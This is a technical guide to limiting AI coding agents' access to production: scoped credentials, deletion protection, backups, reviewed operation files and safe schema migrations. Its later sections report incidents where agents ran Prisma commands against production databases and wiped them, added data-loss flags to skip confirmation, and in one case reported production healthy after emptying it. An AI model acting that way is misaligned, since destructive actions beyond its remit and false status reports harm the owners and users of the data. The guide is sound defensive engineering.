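The database will reject an attempt by this role to delete a booking, whatever the agent's instructions. The administrator should also check which stored functions the role can call, because some functions run with their owner's rights and can write even when the caller can't. Even a read-only query can slow the live database if it is heavy, and anything the agent reads may end up in its logs or the model provider's systems. A copy of the database with the personal details removed is safer for most investigations.

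This step slows the agent down the most. The agent can still diagnose a problem as quickly as before, but every fix now has to wait for a pull request or an approval, which might add a few minutes when a reviewer is available and several hours overnight.

**3. The team moves production credentials out of the agent's environment.** The agent should run in a container, a virtual machine or a separate user account without a developer's home directory. The team then revokes the tokens it found and issues ones with narrower permissions to programs that still need them. Deleting the file that held a token isn't enough, because copies may survive in backups or shell histories. A command gateway can handle the remaining writes.

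CI needs the same treatment. Railway recommends deploying with a token limited to one environment and keeping it in the CI provider's secret store or as a "sealed" variable. Railway passes a sealed value to running services but never displays it or returns it through the API, so a leaked login cannot reveal it. Nobody can read the old value back, so the team should check that a new credential works before revoking the old one.

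Developers lose some convenience. For example, Railway's command-line tool doesn't supply sealed values, so engineers can't run a program on a laptop with production settings as easily. Replacing old tokens may take several days because some will still be used by jobs that everyone had forgotten.

**4. Turn on deletion protection.** Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. Commenters on Hacker News pointed out that an agent would answer an ordinary "are you sure?" prompt, or make a second API call if the deletion needed two. They also describe a setting on some AWS services that blocks deletion until a separate request switches it off. An agent with permission to change that setting can send both requests, so the agent's identity must lack the right to change the setting as well as the right to delete.

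One commenter objected that requiring a person for every destructive action would make automated removal impossible. Teams need to clear test environments automatically, so it makes sense to protect only production resources. A waiting period like Railway's 48 hours is a useful addition because it also lets teams undo deletions that people make by mistake, provided someone notices in time.

Deletion protection adds a few minutes to a deliberate deletion. A Terraform change that replaces a protected database will also fail until someone turns the protection off, which is annoying during planned work but is what the setting is meant to do.

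**5. Backups under another identity.** The credential that can delete the database should have no control over its backups. A simple way to do this is to send a daily copy to a separate cloud account or another provider, where neither the agent nor the production administrators can delete it before a set date. This also protects against deletions by SQL, which volume protection does not. Restoring from a daily copy can still lose up to a day of data, so a company that takes bookings all day may want more frequent copies.

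The copies take up storage but don't slow the agent. The team should practise a restore at least once, partly to learn how long it takes. Crane learned only after the deletion that the newest backup he could restore was three months old.

**6. Test that the routes are shut.** Someone opens a terminal in the agent's environment, under the agent's identity, and tries each route on the list. A few harmless commands cover a good deal:

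```bash
aws sts get-caller-identity
kubectl auth can-i delete pods -n production
psql "$PRODUCTION_URL" -c "CREATE TABLE route_test (id int)"
```

The first command shows which AWS identity the agent is using, if any. The second should return "no". The team runs the third against every production database address in the inventory, and each attempt should fail. If one succeeds, it leaves behind only an empty table, and the team knows which login to revoke.

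To test deletion, an administrator creates a throwaway volume or database under the same rules as the real ones, and the tester tries to delete it as the agent. This can answer questions that the documentation doesn't. For example, Railway's guide states that an Editor cannot delete services or projects, but doesn't mention volumes. The tester should also try the deletion through each MCP server, from a sub-agent, and by calling the API directly with any token that remains.

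The first round probably takes half a day. The team can then script most of the checks and run them on a schedule and whenever someone adds a tool or changes a role. The checks only cover the routes on the list, and a developer can put a new token on the agent's disk at any time, so the team should also repeat the search for credentials.

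## Turning one-off operations into reviewed files

Once a team has blocked its agent's direct routes to production, the agent can propose a one-off operation by writing the complete command in a file. After a person reviews and merges the file, a separate program runs the command with a credential that the agent does not hold. The merge can start the run automatically, or someone can start it later.

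The program that runs the command can be a Kubernetes controller, Terraform, a CI pipeline or the application itself. These differ in when they would run the command again and in what the person who starts the run can still change, so a team should check both before choosing one. A cache purge after a release, for example, works differently in each.

### The purge as a file

A content delivery network (CDN) keeps copies of a website's files on servers near its visitors. Suppose an online shop releases version 42 of its web service with new stylesheets and scripts. Some visitors will keep getting the old files until someone purges those files from the CDN, which makes it fetch fresh copies. The shop uses CloudFront, Amazon's CDN, where a purge is called an invalidation. To do this by hand, an engineer would run the command documented in AWS's *create-invalidation* with the ID of the CDN distribution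 and the paths to clear.

The agent can write the same command into a Kubernetes Job:

```yaml
apiVersion: batch/v1
kind: Job
metadata:
  name: purge-cdn
  annotations:
    argocd.argoproj.io/hook: PostSync
spec:
  backoffLimit: 2
  template:
    spec:
      serviceAccountName: cdn-purger
      restartPolicy: Never
      containers:
        - name: purge
          image: amazon/aws-cli:2.17.0
          args:
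            - cloudfront
            - create-invalidation
            - --distribution-id=EDFDVBD6EXAMPLE
            - --invalidation-batch
            - '{"CallerReference": "shop-v42",
                "Paths": {"Quantity": 1, "Items": ["/assets/*"]}}'
```

The annotation makes this Job a hook, which Argo CD runs at a set point in each sync. According to Argo CD's *Sync Phases and Waves*, PreSync hooks run before Argo CD applies the other files, Sync hooks run while it applies them, and PostSync hooks run only when everything else is in place and healthy. The purge belongs in PostSync because, if it ran earlier, the CDN could fetch the old stylesheet again from a pod still running version 41.

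The service account `cdn-purger` supplies the credential. An administrator links it to a cloud role that can only purge this one distribution. The agent can name the account in a file but can't log in with it. However, any command in the file runs with the account's rights, and a command that printed the credential to a log would reveal it to anyone who reads the log. The reviewer therefore has to check the command and the account name whenever either changes.

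For the release, the agent changes two lines in one pull request:

```diff
 # web.yaml
-          image: registry.example.com/shop:v41
+          image: registry.example.com/shop:v42
 # purge-cdn.yaml
-            - '{"CallerReference": "shop-v41",
+            - '{"CallerReference": "shop-v42",
```

The reviewer sees a new program version and a new reference for the purge, with the paths unchanged. After the merge and the sync, Argo CD replaces the pods, waits for the new ones to become healthy, and creates the Job, which sends the purge request to CloudFront and exits.

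A Job can succeed before the cache is clear. The sample response in AWS's *Use CreateInvalidation with a CLI* has the status "InProgress", so the command finishes before the purge does. Argo CD checks only the Job and treats an exit code of 0 as success. The team can add a second command that waits for CloudFront to finish the purge.

### When the hook runs again

Hooks run on every full sync, even if nothing relevant to them has changed. According to Argo CD, a self-heal (an automatic correction of drift), a manual sync or a change to an unrelated part of the application can trigger such a run. If a colleague later raises the number of replicas, the sync will run the purge again.

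A repeated purge does no lasting harm, but many more requests reach the shop's own servers until the CDN refills its cache. At a busy hour, this could slow the site.

The `CallerReference` in the file prevents a repeat purge. According to the *create_invalidation* reference page for Boto3, Amazon's Python library, if a second request has the same reference and is otherwise identical, CloudFront returns the details of the earlier purge and doesn't start another. The team has to set the value deliberately because some tools generate a new one each time. Ansible's *community.aws.cloudfront_invalidation module* defaults to the current date and time, so a script that relies on the default will purge on every run.

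A fixed reference causes a problem when the team rolls back. Reverting the pull request restores both version 41 and the reference `shop-v41`, which CloudFront has already processed. CloudFront would then skip the purge, and visitors would keep getting version 42's stylesheets with version 41's pages. Whoever reverts the release also needs to write a new reference, such as `shop-v41-rollback`. A better option is to use a unique deployment number as the reference.

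Other operations need their own protection against repeated runs. Argo CD notes that most migration tools record which steps they have applied, so teams can run them as hooks. It advises that manual scripts keep a similar record. For example, a script might write a row to a small table when it finishes and exit early on later runs if it finds that row.

Keeping the finished Job in the cluster can also help. By default, Argo CD deletes the previous hook Job just before it creates the next one. An example from NetApp instead deletes the Job only if it failed, and describes the Job as running once, after the first sync. This probably works because the successful Job still exists under the same name at the next sync. The protection is lost if anyone deletes the Job, so it is weaker than a reference that CloudFront itself checks. Kubernetes' timed cleanup is also a poor match for hooks, because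 if it deletes a Job before Argo CD has read the result, the sync can wait for a Job that no longer exists.

Hooks can also fail to run when the team needs them. Argo CD skips them in a selective sync, in which an engineer applies only some of the resources. An engineer who syncs only the web service will release version 42 without a purge.

A Job without the hook annotation avoids most of this. The controller creates it once and leaves it alone while it exists. The team gives it a new name for each release, such as `purge-cdn-v42`, because Kubernetes does not allow changes to the program settings of an existing Job. To make the Job wait for the new pods, the team can put it in a later "sync wave", a numbered group that Argo CD applies only after the earlier groups are healthy.

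Neither form suits work that takes hours. The sync stays open while a hook runs and may time out. Ending the sync does not stop work the hook has already started. Argo CD recommends a specialised controller or workflow engine for long jobs.

### Terraform actions

Because a purge does not fit Terraform's model of resources, engineers used to attach such commands to resources through workarounds, as Schmidt describes. Since version 1.14, they can write an `action` block instead. An action is a preset operation that comes with a provider, Terraform's plug-in for a particular cloud or service. HashiCorp's *Terraform actions* names CloudFront invalidation among the AWS tasks that actions can perform, and the shop's purge might look like this:

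```hcl
action "aws_cloudfront_create_invalidation" "assets" {
  config {
    distribution_id = "EDFDVBD6EXAMPLE"
    paths           = ["/assets/*"]
  }
}

resource "terraform_data" "release" {
  input = "v42"
  lifecycle {
    action_trigger {
      events  = [after_update]
      actions = [action.aws_cloudfront_create_invalidation.assets]
    }
  }
}
```

HashiCorp's *Invoke an action* says that actions do not affect resource state, so Terraform cannot tell from its state file whether the purge has already happened. The second block makes up for this with a `terraform_data` resource, which only stores a value, here the release number. When a pull request changes "v41" to "v42", Terraform updates the stored value and then runs the purge. Schmidt uses the same technique with a fingerprint of a file, so that an action runs whenever the file's contents change.

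If someone applies the configuration again without changing the release number, Terraform has nothing to update and does not purge. If the team rolls back to "v41", the value changes and Terraform correctly purges again. In both cases this works better than the hook with a fixed reference. However, Terraform does not wait for Argo CD to finish replacing the pods, so it could purge before the new version is live. The method fits best if Terraform also deploys the release, or if a pipeline runs Terraform once the new version is live.

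The reviewer can see the purge in Terraform's plan, or dry run, if the team generates one for each pull request. The plan groups actions under the resource that triggers them. HashiCorp's hosted service, HCP Terraform, also adds a line such as "Actions: 2 to invoke" to the plan's heading, as the company's *Manage and view runs* describes.

Attaching the trigger to a real resource, such as the CDN distribution, is riskier. HashiCorp warns that an `after_update` trigger can then fire when Terraform corrects drift in the resource, even if the files haven't changed. Releasebot's *Terraform Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists three settings for failed actions, introduced in version 1.16.0 in August 2026. `halt`, the default, stops the apply. `continue` logs a warning and continues the apply. `taint` stops the apply and marks the resource for replacement on the next one. With `taint` set on the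 distribution, one failed purge would lead Terraform to destroy and rebuild the shop's CDN.

The default has a quieter defect. By the time the purge fails, Terraform has probably already stored "v42", so the next apply finds nothing to update and never retries. Someone then has to start the purge directly:

```bash
terraform apply -invoke=action.aws_cloudfront_create_invalidation.assets
```

This command runs only the named action and leaves the rest of the configuration alone.

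### Crossplane Operations

Crossplane extends Kubernetes clusters to manage cloud resources. Its ordinary objects describe a state that Crossplane keeps enforcing. An Operation instead runs a series of functions once, to completion. Crossplane's suggested uses for Operations include backups, rolling upgrades and certificate rotation.

For the purge, the team would write a function that calls CloudFront, and the agent would propose an Operation that names the function and the paths. The function gets its credential from a Kubernetes secret. When Argo CD creates the merged Operation in the cluster, Crossplane runs it and stores each step's output in the Operation's status. Later syncs should leave the completed Operation alone. If someone deletes it, Argo CD will probably recreate it, as it does with deleted Jobs, and the purge will run again.

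A failure can also cause completed steps to run again. Crossplane retries a failed Operation up to five times by default, and each retry starts from the first step. If the first step purges the cache and the second fails to post a message to the team's chat, every retry purges the cache again unless the function sends the same reference each time.

Two related objects create Operations automatically. A CronOperation creates one on a schedule. By default, a new run can start before the previous one finishes, so Crossplane recommends the `Forbid` policy for work such as backups. A team can also set a deadline, after which Crossplane skips a late run. A WatchOperation creates an Operation whenever a chosen Kubernetes resource changes, and passes the changed resource to the function. The shop could use one to watch its web deployment, but adding replicas also changes a deployment, so the function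 would have to check that the program version has changed before purging.

Engineers can preview an Operation with `crossplane operation render`, which runs its functions locally and prints the resulting Kubernetes resources. This works well for functions that only change Kubernetes resources. A function that calls CloudFront would presumably make a real call during the preview if it had a working credential, so the preview should run without one.

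Operations are still an alpha feature, and administrators have to enable them. Upbound, the company behind Crossplane, says in *Feature Lifecycle* that alpha features are not ready for production and may change or disappear without notice. Operations also can't yet delete Kubernetes resources, and they take control of any field they change, which can cause conflicts with other controllers. A team with a working Job has little reason to switch to Operations yet.

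### Scripts run by a pipeline

Many teams can set up a simpler arrangement with what they already have. The purge command sits in a script in the repository, and a CI workflow runs the script after a merge or when someone starts the workflow manually. The CI service holds the credential.

GitHub lets a team set up a protected "environment" with required reviewers. A workflow job that uses the environment can't start or read its secrets until one of them approves. The purge then has two approvals, one for the script and one for running it now. The second approver can check that the new version is live and that the site isn't at its busiest.

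The team should also restrict the environment to the main branch. A manual workflow started from another branch uses that branch's version of the script. Without the restriction, an approver who remembers reviewing the script last month might let an unreviewed version run.

Some CI services offer a ready-made purge step, which shortens the file but can hide how much it purges. In Buddy's *CloudFront*, the `purge_all` setting clears the whole distribution unless `base_url` limits it to a prefix such as `/static`. Deleting the `base_url` line would make the step purge everything, and a reviewer who saw only a removed line could easily miss that.

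A pipeline does not track whether an operation has already succeeded. Anyone allowed to re-run the workflow can repeat the operation, so the script needs the same fixed reference as the Job. As with other push jobs, the repository's automation can also access the production credential.

### Tasks inside the application

Application frameworks for one-off tasks suit work on stored data, because the task can use the application's own code and database connection. Shopify's *Maintenance Tasks* is one for Rails, a Ruby web framework. An engineer or agent writes a task as a class whose `collection` method selects the records and whose `process` method defines what to do with each one. The team reviews, merges and deploys the class like any other code. The task runs only when someone presses "Run" on a web page or starts it from a command line.

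The framework mainly serves backfills. It can pause and resume a task, and it can hold the task back while the database is overloaded. It also allows tasks without a collection, which can call an outside service, so the shop could write its purge this way:

```ruby
class PurgeCdnTask < MaintenanceTasks::Task
  no_collection
  attribute :path, :string
  validates :path, inclusion: { in: ["/assets/*", "/images/*"] }

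  def process
    Cdn.purge(path)
  end
end
```

Whoever starts the task enters a path, and the framework rejects any value that is not on the reviewed list.

Shopify advises using maintenance tasks for work that "should not repeat", but its instructions don't describe a lock that prevents a second run. Even within one run, an interruption can cause the framework to process some records twice, so each `process` step should be idempotent.

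The company Fullscript runs about 250 such tasks, and its experience suggests what a busy team will need to add. Its article *Scaling Shopify's Maintenance Tasks, Part 1* calls the plain text boxes for parameters "a minefield", because people typed impossible dates or misspelt options and found out only after the run had started. Fullscript's engineers replaced the boxes with dropdowns and date pickers, and hid passwords that had been readable in the run history. *Scaling Shopify's Maintenance Tasks, Part 3* says the standard setup did not record who had started a run, and that logs were lost when Kubernetes replaced a pod. Fullscript now stores both. Fullscript gives no error counts from before or after the changes, so their benefit is hard to judge.

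Any Fullscript engineer can now run any task from a browser without special production access. This is convenient, but an agent that controls an engineer's browser could also run any of the 250 tasks. A merged task also stays available after it is no longer needed. Fullscript's weekly check opens a ticket for the owning team when a task has not run for 60 days, and a person decides whether to delete it. Where agents are involved, the team should probably delete a one-off task soon after it succeeds.

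### Where the run can differ from the review

**The operation may never run.** A merged file records that someone approved the purge, but the cache may still hold the old stylesheets. Someone may still need to start the sync in Argo CD or press "Run" on a maintenance task. If nobody has enabled Operations in Crossplane, a merged Operation stays in the cluster with an empty status and does not run. An agent that reports "the cache is purged" because its pull request was merged may be wrong, so it needs read access to the result of the run.

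**Someone can supply different parameters.** Suppose the Terraform file contains `paths = var.purge_paths` instead of a fixed list. The reviewer approves only the variable's name, and its value can change later. HashiCorp's *Runs API reference* states that whoever creates a run can set variables for that run alone, and that these override the workspace's values. The reviewed action could purge `/*`, which covers the entire site. Free text is worse in a pipeline, because a carelessly written script may run part of the input as another command.

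The simplest remedy is to write the values into the file, so that a new path needs a new pull request. If that is too slow, the file can list the permitted values, as the Ruby task does. If nobody can list them in advance, a person should approve the exact values at run time.

**People and agents can start actions directly.** The `-invoke` flag runs an action without a new pull request. When the command runs on a laptop, Terraform reads that laptop's files, which may differ from the merged ones. HashiCorp's *Manage Terraform actions* describes a web page in HCP Terraform for invoking actions, and HashiCorp's *How to run Terraform Actions using API* shows how to start one with a single request and a token.

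Direct runs are useful for retrying a failed purge, and HCP Terraform keeps a record of them. But the review covered only what the action does, so nobody has reviewed the decision to run it at a particular time. The team should treat any token that can start and apply these runs as a production credential and keep it out of the agent's environment. The agent could request a run as long as a person has to confirm the plan before Terraform applies it.

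**The reviewer approves code without seeing its effect.** From the line `/assets/*`, the reviewer can't tell how many files the CDN holds under that path or whether the shop's servers could supply them all again this afternoon. A Terraform plan lists the purge but does not estimate the load on those servers. For changes to stored data, previewing the affected rows shortly before the run can help.

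Part of the check can go into the reviewed file. Shopify's tasks check measures such as how far the database's copies have fallen behind. If the database is unhealthy, the task stops and tries again, after 30 seconds by default. The shop's purge script could similarly check traffic and exit if it is above a set limit. The reviewer then approves the limit, and the script applies it to the traffic at run time, which the reviewer could not have known.

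Review loses much more of its value when the file leaves the decision to a language model. Upbound's tutorial *Create an AI-augmented operation* shows how to create Operations whose functions call a model to detect and diagnose problems. If such a function can also make changes, the reviewer can check its instructions and permissions but not the change it will choose. It is safer to have the function write a diagnosis and an agent turn that into another pull request.

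### Comparing the mechanisms

The table assumes that the agent can write only to its own branch and that the team enforces review on the main branch.

| Mechanism | When it runs again | Are parameters reviewed? | Approval point | Record of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Kubernetes Job | If someone deletes the finished Job or changes its name | Yes, in the file | Merge | Job status and logs, until deletion |
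| Argo CD hook | At every full sync | Yes, in the file | Merge, plus the sync if it is manual | Sync result, and by default the Job until the next run |
| Terraform action | At each trigger event or direct invocation | Yes, unless the file uses variables | Merge, plus confirmation of the plan if required | Run history in HCP Terraform, nothing in the state file |
| Crossplane Operation | After a failure, from the first step, or if someone deletes it | Yes, in the file | Merge | Output of each step in the Operation's status |
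| Pipeline script | At each trigger or manual re-run | Yes, unless the workflow accepts inputs | Merge, plus an approver for the run if required | CI log |
| Maintenance task | Whenever someone starts it | Only the permitted values, if the code lists them | Merge | Run history in the application, with the user's name if configured |

For the shop's purge, the Argo CD hook with a fixed reference is probably the best choice, because it runs at the right moment and repeating it does nothing. A team without Argo CD can get a similar result with a pipeline script that first checks which version is live. If an accidental repeat would cost money or lose data, a plain Job or a pipeline with its own approver is a better starting point than a hook, and the script should still check whether it has already run.

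## Running schema migrations

A schema migration can run as a sync hook, like the shop's cache purge. Teams that use Argo CD usually make it a PreSync hook, so that new columns exist before the new version of the program starts. A reviewer can read the migration's SQL in the commit but can't determine its effect from the file alone, because that depends on the database it runs against.

A tutorial from Atlas, the schema tool behind the controller that Tamir proposed, contains a good example. Atlas adds a required email column to a table of users, which comes down to one statement:

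```sql
ALTER TABLE users ADD COLUMN email varchar(100) NOT NULL;
```

A migration that adds an email column works in the tutorial, where the table has no users yet. In PostgreSQL, the same diff fails on a table with even one row, because the existing user has no email address and the column doesn't allow empty values.

### What the diff leaves out

Adding an optional column to a PostgreSQL table usually takes milliseconds, however large the table is, but changing a column's type may rewrite every row, which can take hours on a large table.

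Most forms of `ALTER TABLE` in PostgreSQL also need an exclusive lock, if only for a moment, and no other query can use the table while the migration holds the lock. If a long report is already reading the table, the migration waits for the report to finish, and every later query waits behind the migration. A migration that takes ten milliseconds to run can therefore block the shop's checkout until the report finishes. The usual protection is a line such as `SET lock_timeout = '5s'` at the top of the file, which makes the migration fail if it can't get the lock within five seconds.

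A migration with several statements can also stop halfway. Atlas (2025) gives an example using the migration tool golang-migrate and a MySQL database. The migration creates a products table and an orders table, then tries to add a rule that every order must refer to an existing product. MySQL rejects the rule because the product names have no unique key. By then both tables exist, and the database matches neither the old version nor the new one.

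PostgreSQL avoids most of these half-finished states because it can run a group of schema changes as a transaction, which either applies completely or not at all. Some statements can't run inside a transaction, notably `CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY`, which builds an index without blocking writes. Atlas' *The Myth of Down Migrations* (2024) describes putting such statements in separate migrations.

The migration tool's record can be wrong. A developer on Atlassian's forum reports, in *Introducing forge-sql-orm*, that the platform's time limit can cut off a run after a heavy `ALTER TABLE` has finished but before the tool has logged it. If that statement added a column, the next run fails because the column already exists.

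### Versioned files and declarative schemas

In a versioned workflow, which Flyway and Liquibase made common, each change is a separate file with a version number or ID. The tool keeps a database table of the files it has applied and runs the missing ones in order. A developer or agent works out the steps when writing the file, and the reviewer normally sees the exact SQL. If someone has since altered the live table by hand, the team may find out only when the migration fails.

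In a declarative workflow, the repository contains the desired schema, and a tool compares it with the live database and computes the SQL needed to update the database. Atlas supports both workflows. As Tamir explains, its Kubernetes operator, a controller for database schemas, accepts either an `AtlasMigration` object that points to a folder of versioned files or an `AtlasSchema` object that contains the desired schema.

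Reviewers need to see the SQL that the migration tool computes, because a declarative schema file alone doesn't show how the tool will make a change. If the line for a column called `mail` disappears from the file and a line for `email` appears, the tool might rename the column, or it might drop `mail` with all its data and add an empty `email`.

Atlas can compute the SQL before the merge. A CI job compares the proposed schema with the target database and posts the planned statements in the pull request. After the merge, a second job stores the plan as approved. When the new schema reaches the cluster, the Atlas operator looks for an approved plan to migrate the database from its current schema to the new one, and applies it without further approval.

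If someone has changed the live schema in the meantime, no approved plan fits, and the operator follows one of Atlas's three review policies. `ALWAYS` pauses every unapproved change until a person accepts it, `WARNING` pauses if the analysis finds any problem, and `ERROR` pauses only for severe problems, which by default means destructive changes such as dropping a column. `ERROR` would presumably allow a column type change that rewrites a huge table, since that isn't destructive. `ALWAYS` is the better setting for a production database whose schema an agent can edit.

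| | Versioned files | Declarative, approved in the pull request | Declarative, approved at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | The exact SQL | The desired schema and the computed SQL | The desired schema first, the SQL later on an approval page |
| Where the steps come from | The author, before the commit | A CI job connected to the target database | The operator, in the cluster |
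| If the live schema has changed | The file runs anyway and may fail | The operator finds no matching plan and follows the policy | The computed SQL allows for the change |

Approval in the pull request is probably the best fit for agents, but it may expose a database login to them. Atlas's guide stores the database's connection string, which includes the login, in the repository's secrets and uses it in a job that runs on every pull request. An agent that can edit workflow files on its own branch might change that job to use the login for something else. Planning should only require reading the schema, so the team can give the job a read-only login and keep the login with write access inside the cluster.

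### Why prewritten down migrations fail

Many versioned migration tools let the author write a "down" file that reverses each "up" file. Reverting a commit doesn't run its down file. Argo CD would deploy the earlier release with that release's migration files, which don't include the down file because the reverted commit added it. Tamir says most tools then silently leave the database unchanged, so it no longer matches Git.

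Running the down file by hand can fail or lose data. A down file is written to reverse a migration that succeeded, but a team often wants to undo a migration because it failed. If the up file was supposed to add two columns but added only one, a down file that removes both will fail too. If the up migration succeeded, removing the columns deletes their data, as it would in any other revert.

*The Myth of Down Migrations*, by an engineer at Atlas, reports that he had worked on projects with thousands of down files and never applied one in a real environment. It also reports that Atlas interviewed engineers and found only one team that routinely used these files in production.

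Atlas sells an alternative and publishes pages that rate its rollback above Flyway's and Liquibase's. It gives no data from the interviews, and engineers who agree to talk to a migration vendor may well be less happy with their tools than most. Prisma's *Generating down migrations* still explains how to prepare a down file and apply it to production after a failed migration. The technical objections are more convincing than the interviews, because any team can reproduce the problems on a test database.

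Atlas's *Down Migrations* describes an alternative that computes the reversal from the database's current state, so it can handle a half-applied migration. On MySQL, it undoes one statement at a time and records each, so it can resume after a failure. Before dropping a table or column, it checks that doing so would not delete any data. In production, this check will often stop the rollback because customers start filling a new column within minutes. Stopping is correct, but it leaves the team without a quick way to undo the migration.

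### Renaming a column in steps

It is safer to arrange the change so that nobody has to reverse the database at all. Suppose the shop wants to rename the `mail` column in its `customers` table to `email`. One statement would do it:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers RENAME COLUMN mail TO email;
```

PostgreSQL renames the `mail` column in an instant, but Kubernetes replaces pods gradually, so the old and new versions run side by side for a while. Every pod still on the old version will fail the next time it queries `mail`. If the new version has a bug, the team can't go back to the old one without changing the column's name back to `mail`.

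The expand-and-contract method adds the new column next to the old one, moves the program and the data to the new column, and then removes the old one. Suppose version 42 of a shop's program is live and every customer must have a `mail` value.

1. **Add the new column.** `ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN email text;` leaves `email` optional, because version 42 doesn't fill it in. Version 42 should otherwise ignore the column. Atlas warns that programs which fetch `SELECT *` and expect a fixed number of columns can break even here.

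2. **Release version 43**, which writes both columns and still reads `mail`.

3. **Copy the old values.** This backfill should wait until the last version 42 pod has gone. While both versions are running, a version 42 pod can update `mail` in a row where version 43 has already filled in `email`. The script should therefore correct every row in which the two columns differ, not only rows where `email` is empty.

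4. **Compare the columns.** The following query should return 0:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM customers WHERE email IS DISTINCT FROM mail;
```

The pipeline can run the query and give the agent only the count, so the agent doesn't have to read customers' addresses. Another migration then makes `email` required and gives it the same indexes as `mail`. PostgreSQL may have to check every row to do this, so on a large table the migration needs the same care over locks as any slow change. After that, the team can't return to version 42, because the database would reject new customers without an `email`.

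5. **Release version 44**, which reads `email` but still writes both columns. If it has a bug, the team can go back to version 43 and lose nothing.

6. **Stop using the old column.** A migration makes `mail` optional, and then version 45 stops writing it. Without that migration, the database would reject every new customer. Version 44 remains a safe fallback, but version 43 would find no address for customers who signed up under version 45.

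7. **Drop `mail`.** A wait of a week or two gives the team time to find reports, exports and other programs that still use it. Only a backup can bring the data back afterwards.

| Step | What an agent may propose | What runs it | Separate approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add `email` | Migration file | Sync hook | No |
| 2. Version 43 | Program code | Ordinary sync | No |
| 3. Backfill | Script | Job or maintenance task | Yes, a person decides when it starts |
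| 4. Compare, then require `email` | Query and migration file | Pipeline, then sync hook | Only if the table is large |
| 5. Version 44 | Program code | Ordinary sync | No |
| 6. Make `mail` optional, version 45 | Migration file and program code | Sync hook, then the sync | No |
| 7. Drop `mail` | Migration file | Pipeline with a required approver | Yes, with a recent backup |

Each step needs its own pull request, and the team should merge it only when the previous step is live. Otherwise the controller may skip an intermediate state, as in the earlier example of a column removed before its data had moved.

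Seven steps are a lot of work to rename a column, which is probably why people skip them. An agent can do most of the tedious work, but it can also write the one-line rename if someone just asks it to rename the column. An automatic check that flags `RENAME COLUMN` and `DROP COLUMN` in migration files is therefore worth having.

### Development commands aimed at production

Agents that bypass this path usually do so with commands meant for a developer's own test database. In Prisma, a TypeScript toolkit for querying and migrating databases, `prisma migrate reset` wipes and recreates the database. `prisma db push` changes the database to match the schema in the code without a migration file, and `drizzle-kit push` does the same in Drizzle, a rival toolkit. Each command acts on whatever database the connection string specifies, and that string is often stored in a `.env` file.

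Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, blames the tools more than the agents. When a command needs confirmation and no person is at the terminal, its error message often names the flag that skips confirmation, such as `--accept-data-loss`, and an agent trying to make the command succeed will probably add it. He cites a case in which a request to change one field ended with 87 dropped tables because the `.env` file pointed at production.

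An agent may also mistake a reset for a repair. In *Agent decides (again) to wipe entire DB*, a Cursor user complains that an agent resorted to a reset when the real fault was a text value in a field that expected an ID. Agents may be unable to use Prisma's ordinary command for creating migrations, `migrate dev`, because Prisma doesn't support it in non-interactive shells. This might lead an agent to use cruder commands.

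Prisma has added guards. Madden writes that version 6.5 stopped offering resets, and that version 6.15 refuses the most destructive commands from a detected agent until a person consents. In July 2026, Prisma extended the check to `db push --accept-data-loss` (Prisma, 2026). These guards work only if Prisma recognises the agent and someone has listed the command as dangerous. Also in July 2026, several people reported losing databases to a command that looks harmless.

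`prisma migrate diff` compares two schemas and prints the differences. If one of them is a folder of migration files, Prisma has to replay the files in a scratch database, called the shadow database, to determine the schema they produce. Many hosting companies don't let Prisma create this database itself, so the user has to supply an address. Prisma empties the shadow database before replaying the files, and *About the shadow database* in its documentation warns against supplying the main database's address.

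*How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, published on 10 July by the blogging software company Wisp, describes Claude Code working in a forgotten copy of the repository where a `.env` file still held an owner-level production login. According to the session log, the agent intended "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." It then ran `migrate diff` with the production address as both the target and the shadow database, and afterwards reported that production was healthy. The first new account appeared in the now-empty database 72 seconds after the command.

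Wisp's CI pipeline was safe because it could run only `migrate deploy` and `migrate status`, neither of which uses a shadow database. However, someone working from a laptop could bypass the pipeline.

### The Supabase reset of July 2026

On 28 July the same command emptied a production database at Supabase. In a Reddit post, whose opening lines appear in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer says they tried Claude Code after hearing a lot about it and lost the entire database within ten minutes. The developer complains that older models had never done this to the project.

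Antipov (2026) retells the rest of the post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, written for a Russian security news site. The developer was reworking a website's comparison pages and had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database. The agent had permission to explore the repository, run commands and repair the schema and content by itself. It ran `migrate diff` with the production address as the shadow database. Prisma emptied the database and rebuilt it from an outdated folder of migrations.

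The reset affected all 22 tables. It deleted nearly 130 entries about tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and the users with their reviews and likes. The `BlogPost` and `ApiKey` tables weren't even recreated empty, because the old migrations didn't include them. Someone had probably changed the schema by hand or with `db push` without writing the migration files. Unlike Wisp's agent, this one noticed the damage within minutes and told the developer.

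Backups restored part of the data, and the developer recovered more from surviving copies elsewhere. According to the AI Incident Database, the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Neither account distinguishes between the data restored from backups and the data the developer had to recreate, but the site needed an unplanned rebuild and someone had to refill the database. The harm was small because it was a personal project.

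Two Railway customers made the same mistake, and neither mentioned an agent. yousefnijim (2026) reported in *Production PostgreSQL data wiped* that 37 tables were found empty on 17 July. azarapersi reported in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake* losing every table in a database with 66 applied migrations. Neither had backups, and Railway told both in automated replies that it could not recover the data. An agent may have written their commands too, but the two cases support Madden's view that the tool is partly at fault.

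A simple fix would be for Prisma to refuse to run when the main and shadow addresses match. That would have stopped Wisp's command, but azarapersi's contained only one address, so Prisma would have had to look elsewhere for the other. Prisma 8 has no shadow database. It plans a migration offline by comparing two versions of the schema description. Each database stores a marker that records its current schema version, and Prisma won't run a migration planned for a different version.

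Madden, who works for Prisma and is promoting this version, concedes that no tool can stop a process with production credentials from opening its own connection and running any command. Separating credentials therefore remains the main safeguard. Wisp's *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* likewise recommends a read-only database user for the agent.

### Trial runs on a copy

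Testing a migration on a copy of the database can catch many mistakes before production. The agent in Neon's guide tested its new column on a branch, a copy that shares storage with the original until one of them changes. Neon's MCP server has one tool that prepares the trial and another that completes the migration on the main database. A team that requires its agent's changes to go through pull requests should let the agent use only the first tool and have it put the tested SQL in a pull request.

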